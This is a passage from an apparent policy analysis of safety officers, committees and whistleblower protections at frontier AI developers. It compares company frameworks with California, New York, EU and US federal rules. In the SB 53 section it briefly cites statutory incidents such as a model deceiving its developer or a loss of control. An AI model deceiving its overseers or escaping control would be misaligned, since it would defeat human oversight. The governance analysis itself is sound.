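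A single surviving office is too little evidence to tell which advantage mattered. It may also have survived because the company found it easier to tolerate. A former member of Ethics and Society said that product teams often could not see how the office's principles applied to them, and that the team's job was to show them. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that guidance on responsible AI was too abstract to use in daily work. Microsoft may have lost some of the people who made its rules usable, while keeping those who wrote them.

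Some safety teams and roles outside legal departments have also lasted. Google DeepMind has had researchers working on technical AI safety since about 2016, and Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, though no law required either.

### Comparing voluntary teams with mandated posts

Twitter comes closest to a direct test, because it had both a voluntary ethics team and a legally required DPO when Musk took over. Days after layoffs ended the ethics team, the chief privacy officer, who was also the DPO, resigned. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervised Twitter under the GDPR, asked about a replacement, and the company soon named an acting DPO. No regulator could ask it to rebuild the ethics team. The legal mandate kept the DPO post filled, but it didn't keep an experienced officer in it, and filling the post doesn't show that the successor had any influence.

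One company isn't enough to estimate how much longer mandated functions last than voluntary ones. Press reports can't settle this either, because they record closures but not the total number of teams. Eight reported closures would mean a failure rate of 80% if there were ten teams, but 4% if there were 200. Small teams at little-known companies may also close, or survive, without press coverage.

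The number of closures depends on what counts as one, because a team that moves to another department with its staff and budget intact has not ended in the same sense as one whose members all lose their jobs. In August 2026 TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, although TNW had already listed three others in July. Many accounts also leave out Meta's separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, which Meta closed in 2022.

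The functions also differ in purpose, since Superalignment did research on future systems, while a DPO checks whether an organisation obeys existing law. A company may reasonably end a research programme that has failed or finished, but it must keep complying with the law. The Office of Responsible AI, which survived, is much more like a DPO's office. Comparing only the closed research teams with DPOs would therefore exaggerate the effect of a mandate.

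Deng and colleagues found that companies create roles and internal rules because they expect regulation, even before any law applies. Some voluntary teams may have existed because companies expected such laws, and may have become easier to close when those laws seemed less likely.

Counting posts can also make mandates look more effective than they are, because a post can outlast the person who held it. MF Global kept the post of CRO after removing Michael Roseman, and Google kept its Ethical AI team after losing both leaders. A count would treat both as successes. How long each holder stays is more informative, and so is whether the staff and budget last. Half of the German DPOs in CEDPO's survey had done the job for more than eight years, while the Superalignment team existed for ten months. This comparison is limited because most AI teams are less than eight years old, and a DPO may have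 spent those years at several employers.

A fair study would start with every AI ethics and safety team at a defined group of companies on a fixed date, before anyone knew which teams would close. Researchers would follow each team for several years and record its leader, staff, budget and right to review products. They would count teams still open at the end as having lasted at least that long, and record closures, mergers and changes of leader as separate outcomes. The best comparisons would be with voluntary compliance offices that do similar work and with the data protection officer's office at the same companies, since it would face the same layoffs and executives.

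Companies have the necessary staff records but rarely publish them. Archived professional profiles could be a rough substitute. The interviewer for *Minimum Viable Ethics* found participants by searching LinkedIn for job titles such as "responsible AI". Searching by title would miss many people whose titles don't mention the work, such as the volunteers Rakova and colleagues met.

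## What AI companies' documents and current AI laws provide

No law yet requires a frontier AI developer to appoint a legally protected safety officer, but company documents and existing laws cover parts of the role. Companies' safety frameworks describe who decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws on frontier AI, and California's law protects some of the staff who work on AI risks.

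### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 resulting frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. A company that wrote that it "may" do something scored lower than one that wrote that it "will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

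Two of the criteria, an executive risk officer and a central function that coordinates all of the company's work on AI risk, resemble a bank's risk function. The median score on each was 0%.

Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on the executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft received 25% for a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties its framework doesn't clearly define. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 25% for several similar roles. Cohere, whose chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, also received 25%. On the central risk function, the chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 50% for risk teams that have the authority to intervene. The only other companies to score above zero were Naver (25%) and Magic (10%).

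Companies can't easily blame these gaps on the novelty of AI. A company that matched its best peer on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the same calculation gives only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, whereas risk officers, audit functions and board committees are long established in other industries and AI companies have not adopted them.

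But the scores measure documents, so a zero doesn't prove that a company has no such officer. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. A later version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". This change lowered its score, although the councils may still meet. The scores can also overstate what a company does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which has the second-highest governance score.

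None of the study's governance criteria covers how hard it is to remove the risk officer, so Anthropic's 75% reflects only that it has the post and describes its duties.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The new version drops the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, but keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer.

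Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, makes an officer responsible for implementing it. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive approve each report and together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

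On paper, this is more authority than a data protection officer or most bank CROs have. How much more depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, which the policy doesn't specify. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails.

The policy also doesn't state who appoints the officer, how long they serve, or who may remove them. Anthropic commits to maintaining the position and can abolish it only by changing the policy, which requires the board's approval and a public record of the change. Replacing the officer requires neither, so the position is better protected than the person who holds it, as it was at MF Global.

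The policy also does not bar the officer from holding another job. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer (AI Productivity). A co-founder is hard to push aside, which may protect the officer better than any clause in the policy. But a chief science officer helps decide what the company builds, so holding both jobs could create the kind of conflict of interest that *X-FAB Dresden* rules out for a DPO. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

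The 2026 versions strengthened the checks on the officer. Under the earlier policy, staff reported violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can now report them to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors, has also gained powers. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April, and it must approve the reviewers.

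If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This resembles the board's role in banking, except that the directors vote on the decision instead of on the officer's removal. However, the trust's independence is limited. The founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing.

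### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI assigns a committee of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, to challenge its staff's assessments. Staff compile one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group reviews both, judges how much risk would remain and recommends what to do. Stelling and colleagues scored the group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% as a check on management, because OpenAI's framework lets the leadership make decisions without the group's participation. The leadership is also responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

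A committee has some advantages over a single officer. Management can't silence it by dismissing one person, and its members can bring different expertise. But no single member is accountable for a weak recommendation, and management can gradually change the committee's views by replacing its members.

The framework also lets a committee of OpenAI's board demand information and reverse the leadership's decisions, so the directors can act if they learn that the leadership has bypassed the advisory group. The framework scored 90% for this arrangement, while Anthropic, which had no board committee for risk, scored 25%.

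The table compares the two arrangements with the four parts of a protected post.

| Part of the post | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Designation duty | Company policy, which the board can change | Company framework |
| Dismissal protection | None stated | None stated |
| Standing | Works directly with the chief executive and oversees resources | Receives the reports on each model and advises the leadership |
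| Authority | Approves decisions jointly with the chief executive | Recommends, but the leadership can decide without it |

OpenAI's arrangement may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework as its next model, Astra, neared the "critical" threshold for hacking. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still rated the model under that framework. The revision will matter for the advisory group if it settles when, if ever, the leadership may decide without the group.

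### California's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "internal governance practices". The law doesn't prescribe any particular practices, so a company may have a safety officer, a committee or neither.

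California's SB 53 gives some legal backing to roles that companies created voluntarily. If a large developer describes a safety officer in the framework it publishes under the law and then ignores the officer's role, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can delete the role if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and calls its scaling policy voluntary, so breaking a promise in that policy about the Responsible Scaling Officer wouldn't necessarily violate the law.

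SB 53's whistleblower rules are the closest it comes to protecting a role. Unlike most whistleblower laws, it protects only a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a catastrophe that a model helps to cause, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

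A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. According to the text on FindLaw, the company may not retaliate against the employee or use a contract to prevent the report.

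The employee can report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The right to report to a manager brings whistleblower protection closer to a DPO's protection. A safety researcher who warns their boss that a model could cause a catastrophe has made a protected report. But much everyday dissent remains unprotected. An objection that the tests were rushed is protected only if the rush broke the law or created a catastrophic danger, whereas the GDPR also protects a DPO's advice on minor matters.

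An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal costs, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The employee has to show that their report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding for the company, but the employee still has to sue after the retaliation has happened, as under other whistleblower laws.

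SB 53 also doesn't require a company to employ any covered staff. Since coverage depends on an employee's duties, a company that moves a researcher from safety to product work may end that person's protection for future reports. Such duties can change often, as OpenAI's frequent reorganisations show.

### Whether the California law is too narrow

The protection became narrower before the bill passed. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that covered employees and contractors of large developers, but the final law covers only safety staff and excludes contractors. The journalist Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that many potential insiders remain vulnerable. An engineer who notices a danger while working on a product may not count as "responsible" for that risk, and a court may have to decide whether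 the law protects them.

AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either. Some people a company calls contractors may still count as employees, because California defines employment broadly. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to make sure their service providers comply as well.

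The law also doesn't protect external organisations that test models. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that legislators removed these evaluators from the bill at the last minute, although they don't face the same conflict of interest as employees. If a developer ignores an evaluator's warnings, SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluator for taking them to the developer's board or to a regulator.

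The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers shows how SB 53's limits could matter. Tomek Korbak was probably a covered employee, but the law doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It would help him only if he had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or an authority and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. The law probably wouldn't cover Ryan Beiermeister's objections to an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, since they didn't concern a catastrophe.

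Other critics think the provisions go too far. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that they have serious side effects and that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers. The second point has some merit, because the general law already lets any employee report a violation, including a violation of SB 53, to the government or a manager. SB 53 mainly adds the anonymous channel and protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting a violation, but not when reporting a lawful danger.

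The bill's supporters gave clear reasons for having whistleblower rules but hardly any for limiting them to safety staff. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to implement the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing Wiener's stricter bill in 2024. The group regarded whistleblower protection as a way to find out what happens inside companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the removal of contractors and many other cuts to a wish to address opponents' concerns. Wiener told Winshell's newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the organisations involved.

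The law may have had to be narrow to pass. Newsom had already vetoed one AI safety bill, and business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed this one too. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but still calls it a step forward because it protects internal reports and makes companies tell staff about their rights.

### New York and Illinois

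New York's legislature came close to creating a named officer in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but didn't protect them from dismissal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and she and the legislature agreed to replace much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53, which requires companies to describe their internal governance but lets them choose the roles. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

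The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but New York's general law is broader than California's. LawAI explains that New York's law also covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Courts can order the employer to give the person their job back. A contractor who tests models may therefore be better protected under New York's general law than under California's law for AI companies.

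According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), Illinois has also followed California's approach. Under this approach, companies are trusted to design their own risk management but must disclose it, and public bodies can verify what they disclose. The GDPR does almost the opposite by prescribing an officer and the terms of the officer's work. As in New York, a general law also covers retaliation. Since 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees in any job who tell a manager about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

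### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to appoint an AI officer comparable to the DPO. From December 2027 at the earliest, organisations that use a high-risk system, for example to select job applicants, will have to assign competent people to oversee it, and suppliers of these systems will have to set out what their own managers and staff are responsible for. But the people overseeing a system will monitor its behaviour rather than the company's, and the Act doesn't restrict their dismissal.

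Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic" risks. The act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter contains the nearest thing in current AI regulation to a bank's chief risk officer.

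The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, much like the three-lines model with the board added:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives in charge of research and products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development.
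- An internal auditor or similar person gives the board assurance that the system works.

Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements. The separation in the third part would prevent a head of research from monitoring their own department. Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't rule out such self-monitoring. Anthropic has signed the code, but it could comply by giving the monitoring job to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

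Companies that sign the code must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The need for computing power is specific to AI, where a safety team can't check much without running large experiments. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and are independent enough to do so. They also include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, reasonably believing it to be true. The code counts dismissal, demotion, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as retaliation.

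The code provides for standing in some detail but not for protection against dismissal. It does not require the board's consent to remove the executive who monitors risk. The EU's bank directive and the Digital Services Act both contain such a rule, which regulators could have copied.

The code's legal force is also indirect, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that doesn't must show that its own methods are adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act. A company that left the monitoring post empty would therefore not automatically break the law, but it would have to explain how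 it managed the risks without anyone in that post. The code does not give a dismissed risk executive a legal claim of their own.

Such an executive might have a claim under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered reports of violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. Once the person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. But the directive covers breaches of the law, so it offers less to someone who warns of a serious risk that the company is handling lawfully.

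### Mandated AI roles elsewhere

Since December 2023, China has required organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics review committee, rather than appoint an officer. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and members serve for up to five years. The organisation must provide staff and funds and ensure that the committee can work independently. The committee can reject a project, which gives it more formal authority than a DPO or OpenAI's advisory group. Some sensitive work, including algorithms that can sway public opinion, needs a second review by outside experts. The rules protect the committee's independence in general terms but set no specific procedure for removing a member.

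South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows organisations to set up ethics committees but doesn't oblige them to.

In the United States, federal agencies must have a chief AI officer. The White House budget office introduced the requirement under President Biden in March 2024. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the requirement but kept the requirement itself in April 2025, perhaps partly because the officer promotes the use of AI as well as managing its risks. The officer can also waive some of the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, whereas no DPO can waive any part of the GDPR. The budget office's memorandum gives the officer no special protection against removal.

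## Proposals for mandated safety roles at frontier developers

The main proposals for safety roles at frontier developers would have the company name a responsible executive, set up an independent internal function or allow outside reviewers in. Most would not legally limit the company's power to remove the person in the role, a protection that distinguishes data protection officers and heads of risk at European banks from other managers.

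### A named officer

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to designate senior personnel to make sure staff and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

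Anthropic's proposed transparency framework of July 2025 would require large developers to identify at least one corporate officer responsible for implementing their safety framework. They would also have to describe how staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing the developer's framework. The rule would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The blueprint would also protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, but it proposes no additional protection for the officer.

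None of the three limits the company's freedom to replace the person it names. Naming someone still has some value, because a regulator knows whom to question and the officer can't claim that safety was someone else's job. But an officer who is responsible for the framework and easy to replace has a reason to report that it is working.

Under ARI's blueprint, a company should halt development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. The blueprint doesn't specify whose disagreement counts. The named officer could delay a release if their own disagreement counts, but would still have to rely on persuasion if only the regulator's does.

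### An internal audit function

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues for a more independent function. Schuett expects internal auditors to find ineffective practices and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor might, for example, check whether the required tests had finished before executives approved each of the last ten model releases.

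This comes closer to a protected post than the named officer does, because under the internal audit profession's standards the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, though a company could probably satisfy that rule with auditors who understand accounts but not AI models.

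Auditors mostly examine decisions after managers have made them. An auditor who helped decide on a release would later have to audit that decision, which is the same conflict the courts found in *X-FAB Dresden*. Internal audit is therefore better suited to discovering that a company has skipped tests for a year than to stopping an imminent release.

Experts seem to favour both kinds of post. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to answer a survey about 50 practices, including the appointment of a chief risk officer, and 51 replied. About 85% of all answers expressed agreement, and support reached 98% for several practices, among them risk assessments before release and outside audits of models. Because respondents approved of nearly every practice, the survey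 can't show which they would put first. The questions also concerned what companies should do, not whether the law should require a post or protect its holder.

### What the bills in Congress contain

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have made the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and retaliation against whistleblowers national (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new bill dropped the whistleblower provisions, so employees could report a danger but would have no protection afterwards.

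The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in July 2026, creates no protected post. Large developers would have to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow their safety framework. Every year an outside auditor would assess their internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. This wording implies that such people exist, but the bill doesn't expressly require a company to appoint them and gives them no job security. An auditor who has to report on their empowerment could still reasonably ask whether the company had overruled or replaced any of them that year, and the company would have to publish the report with some redactions.

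ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, since the bill would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, presumably including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. But the bill defines such incidents much as SB 53 does, so an employee who learned that the company had skipped a promised test would usually have no incident to report. The government could also choose whether to read a report from the public, while it would have to review every report from a developer.

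Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared, though none of the three is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

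The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention any officer inside AI companies.

The revision also dropped a provision in the July bill that would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the provision's targets. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. So a state could still try out a protected safety officer on its own.

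### Evaluators, verifiers and whistleblowers

These designs are alternatives to a protected officer for getting an unwelcome judgment about a model to someone who can act on it. They differ in what information they give access to and what they control.

| Design | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Several companies side by side, and possibly secret intelligence about threats | Fines, orders and release decisions, through the regulator |
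| Licensed verifiers | Records, systems and staff at each client | Their own findings, which they can send to the regulator |
| Whistleblower law | Whatever any member of staff happens to know | Nothing directly, though a report can start an investigation |
| Protected officer | Early plans, informal discussions and unfinished tests at one company | Whatever the statute grants, from advice to a veto |

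ARI wants standing teams of government examiners at each developer, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. The examiners would test models and inspect how the company works. ARI reasonably argues for doing both, because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that nobody ran the test.

Examiners don't depend on the company for their pay or careers unless they seek a job there. But they arrive with a list of things to check, while an employee may hear that a vice president wants to shorten that list. Ongoing supervision also didn't prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, although supervisors had noticed its weak risk function.

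Capacity is another constraint. OpenAI proposed a federal testing requirement in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that such a requirement could be enforced only to the extent that the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Evaluators with the power to block a model could also do so for bad reasons. ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases on criteria it hasn't specified.

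The July FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private verification organisation. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so executives couldn't hold back a bad report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Neither a data protection officer nor a bank's CRO under the Federal Reserve's rule has a comparable duty to alert a regulator.

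Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers effective. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, told Capitol Releases that a market of accountable verifiers can keep pace with AI better than fixed rules, which can't. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, as HBOS did with KPMG. The July bill would have let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safe. It would also have removed one reason for verifiers to be careful, by making them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

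ARI proposes that the government do all the examining at first, then share the work, and finally assign one of each developer's two verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is needed while there are only about five frontier laboratories, because a government body could be faster and more independent.

Developers will face some outside checks whatever Congress does. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from January 2028. METR (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

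Whistleblower law has the widest reach, because it can protect an engineer who discovers a problem outside their job. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let an employee who suffers retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department doesn't act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and a company couldn't make staff waive these rights by contract. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge the bill strong overall but warn that it may not cover outside evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report a breach of state AI law.

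A whistleblower statute may not clearly cover "duty speech", meaning concerns that someone raises as a normal part of the job. An employer can then argue that a safety researcher who reported a dangerous model wasn't whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) therefore recommends protecting duty speech explicitly. Without such a clause, the law could protect an accountant who mentions a danger but not the safety officer whose job is to look for it. The GDPR avoids this problem because it protects data protection officers for doing their job.

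### The argument for a protected officer

A law that both required a safety officer and restricted the officer's removal would go further than SB 1047, ARI's blueprint or the July FRONTIER Act. The case for such a law depends on four claims: that insiders see danger first, that fear of dismissal keeps them quiet, that the law can remove that fear, and that an officer without it will change what the company does. If any of these claims is false, the officer may achieve nothing.

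**Insiders see danger first.** This is the best supported of the four. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and ARI notes evidence that these models can become dangerously capable before the public has access. At that point, outsiders may not know the model exists.

But the officer is only one of hundreds of insiders. An engineer running an evaluation may see an odd result that appears only as a footnote in the summary the officer gets two weeks later. Outsiders also find things that staff miss, because they don't share the company's assumptions. A legal right of access to raw test results and the people who produced them would partly address these problems. That right is worth little unless the officer can interpret the information, and few people can. By appointing one of those few as its safety officer, a company may also lose a good safety researcher.

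Fear keeps insiders quiet. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left his job because of the lack of protection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 can't have reassured their colleagues, whatever the true reason for it. But people also stay quiet because they like their colleagues, believe in the company or think a worse competitor will win if they slow things down, and no employment statute addresses those motives.

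Pay may matter more than any of them. Frontier developers pay senior staff largely in shares. Suppose a safety officer holds $4 million in shares and expects a successful launch to raise their price by 5%. Approving the launch is then worth $200,000 to the officer, which is an incentive to approve it even if the officer fears no retaliation. A company can also threaten to take shares back. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms.

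The best response is to regulate the safety officer's pay as well as dismissal. The Federal Reserve's rule on chief risk officers regulates pay. Doing so would make the officer's position more secure, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people best qualified for it.

Legal protection from dismissal may not stop safety officers from fearing for their careers. German data protection officers, who can be dismissed only for just cause, worry about their future at least as often as French ones. A manager who can't dismiss an officer can still exclude them from meetings. Few companies build frontier models, so an officer known for blocking releases may also find that no other developer will hire them.

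However, German officers have easier access to top management when they disagree. Protection may work more by making dissent normal than by making people feel safe. But a small damages award several years later does very little to reduce fear.

The weakest claim is that a secure officer changes decisions. MF Global's board heard Michael Roseman's objection and overruled it, and the statistical studies of banks don't show whether powerful CROs reduce losses or cautious banks simply promote their risk officers.

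Dismissal protection can also protect an officer who is no longer independent. After some years among people who want to ship products, the officer may come to see their deadlines as reasonable. Other managers may take less care because somebody else is now in charge of safety, as Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest happened at banks. The public and legislators may also become less watchful. A company could cite its protected officer to reassure them after each release, including releases the officer had opposed in private.

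Supporters can answer that the officer is useful even when executives aren't persuaded. If the officer's objection is on record, the chief executive has to overrule it knowingly, and a regulator can later use the record as a starting point. I would put more weight on this than on the hope that executives will change their minds. It makes the officer mainly a source of reliable information for someone with power over the company, so the case for the role is much stronger where a regulator has that power.

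### Leaving the structure to the company

SB 53 lets developers choose their own internal arrangements, and there are sensible reasons for that. OpenAI uses a committee and Anthropic uses an officer, and nobody knows which works better. Requiring one of them by law would end the chance to compare them. It might also lock in a role designed for the models of 2026, even though companies are already handing parts of their research to AI systems. The OCC gives a similar reason for wanting to release most large banks from its heightened standards.

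Companies have done poorly so far when left to choose, though, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained nothing about an executive risk officer. A company also doesn't need the right to dismiss its safety officer without explanation in order to experiment. A law could let companies decide what form the role takes and require only that whoever fills it, whether one person or a committee, is protected against removal.

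### An invented dismissal under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 April and has promised in its published framework to test first whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. On 1 March the safety officer writes to the chief executive that the tests are unfinished, the danger is serious and the release should wait. On 22 March the company merges its safety and research departments and abolishes the officer's post, and no email links this decision to the officer's warning.

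The table assumes each rule would apply to safety officers as it now applies to the officers or staff it covers. "No special law" means the ordinary American rule that an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason.

| Rule | Who must prove or obtain what | Likely result for the officer | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR ban alone | The motive decides the case, and national law determines who must prove it | Compensation or the job back if the objection was the reason, depending on the country | None |
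| German law | The company must prove just cause, whatever its motive | Probably keeps the post | None, because the officer can only advise |
| EU bank rule | The company must obtain the supervisory board's approval beforehand | Keeps the post unless the directors agree to the removal | Possible, if the directors decide to wait |
| SB 53 | The officer must show that the report contributed to the removal, and the company must then prove that it would have acted anyway | Damages or a court order if the officer wins | None directly |
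| No special law | The company has to prove nothing | Loses the post | None |

If the company also had slides from January in which the chief executive proposed the merger to senior staff, they could decide the case under the GDPR's ban, since they would be evidence that the plan came before the objection. The slides would also help under SB 53, but the company would need clear and convincing evidence, and a court would want to know whether the January plan already abolished the officer's post.

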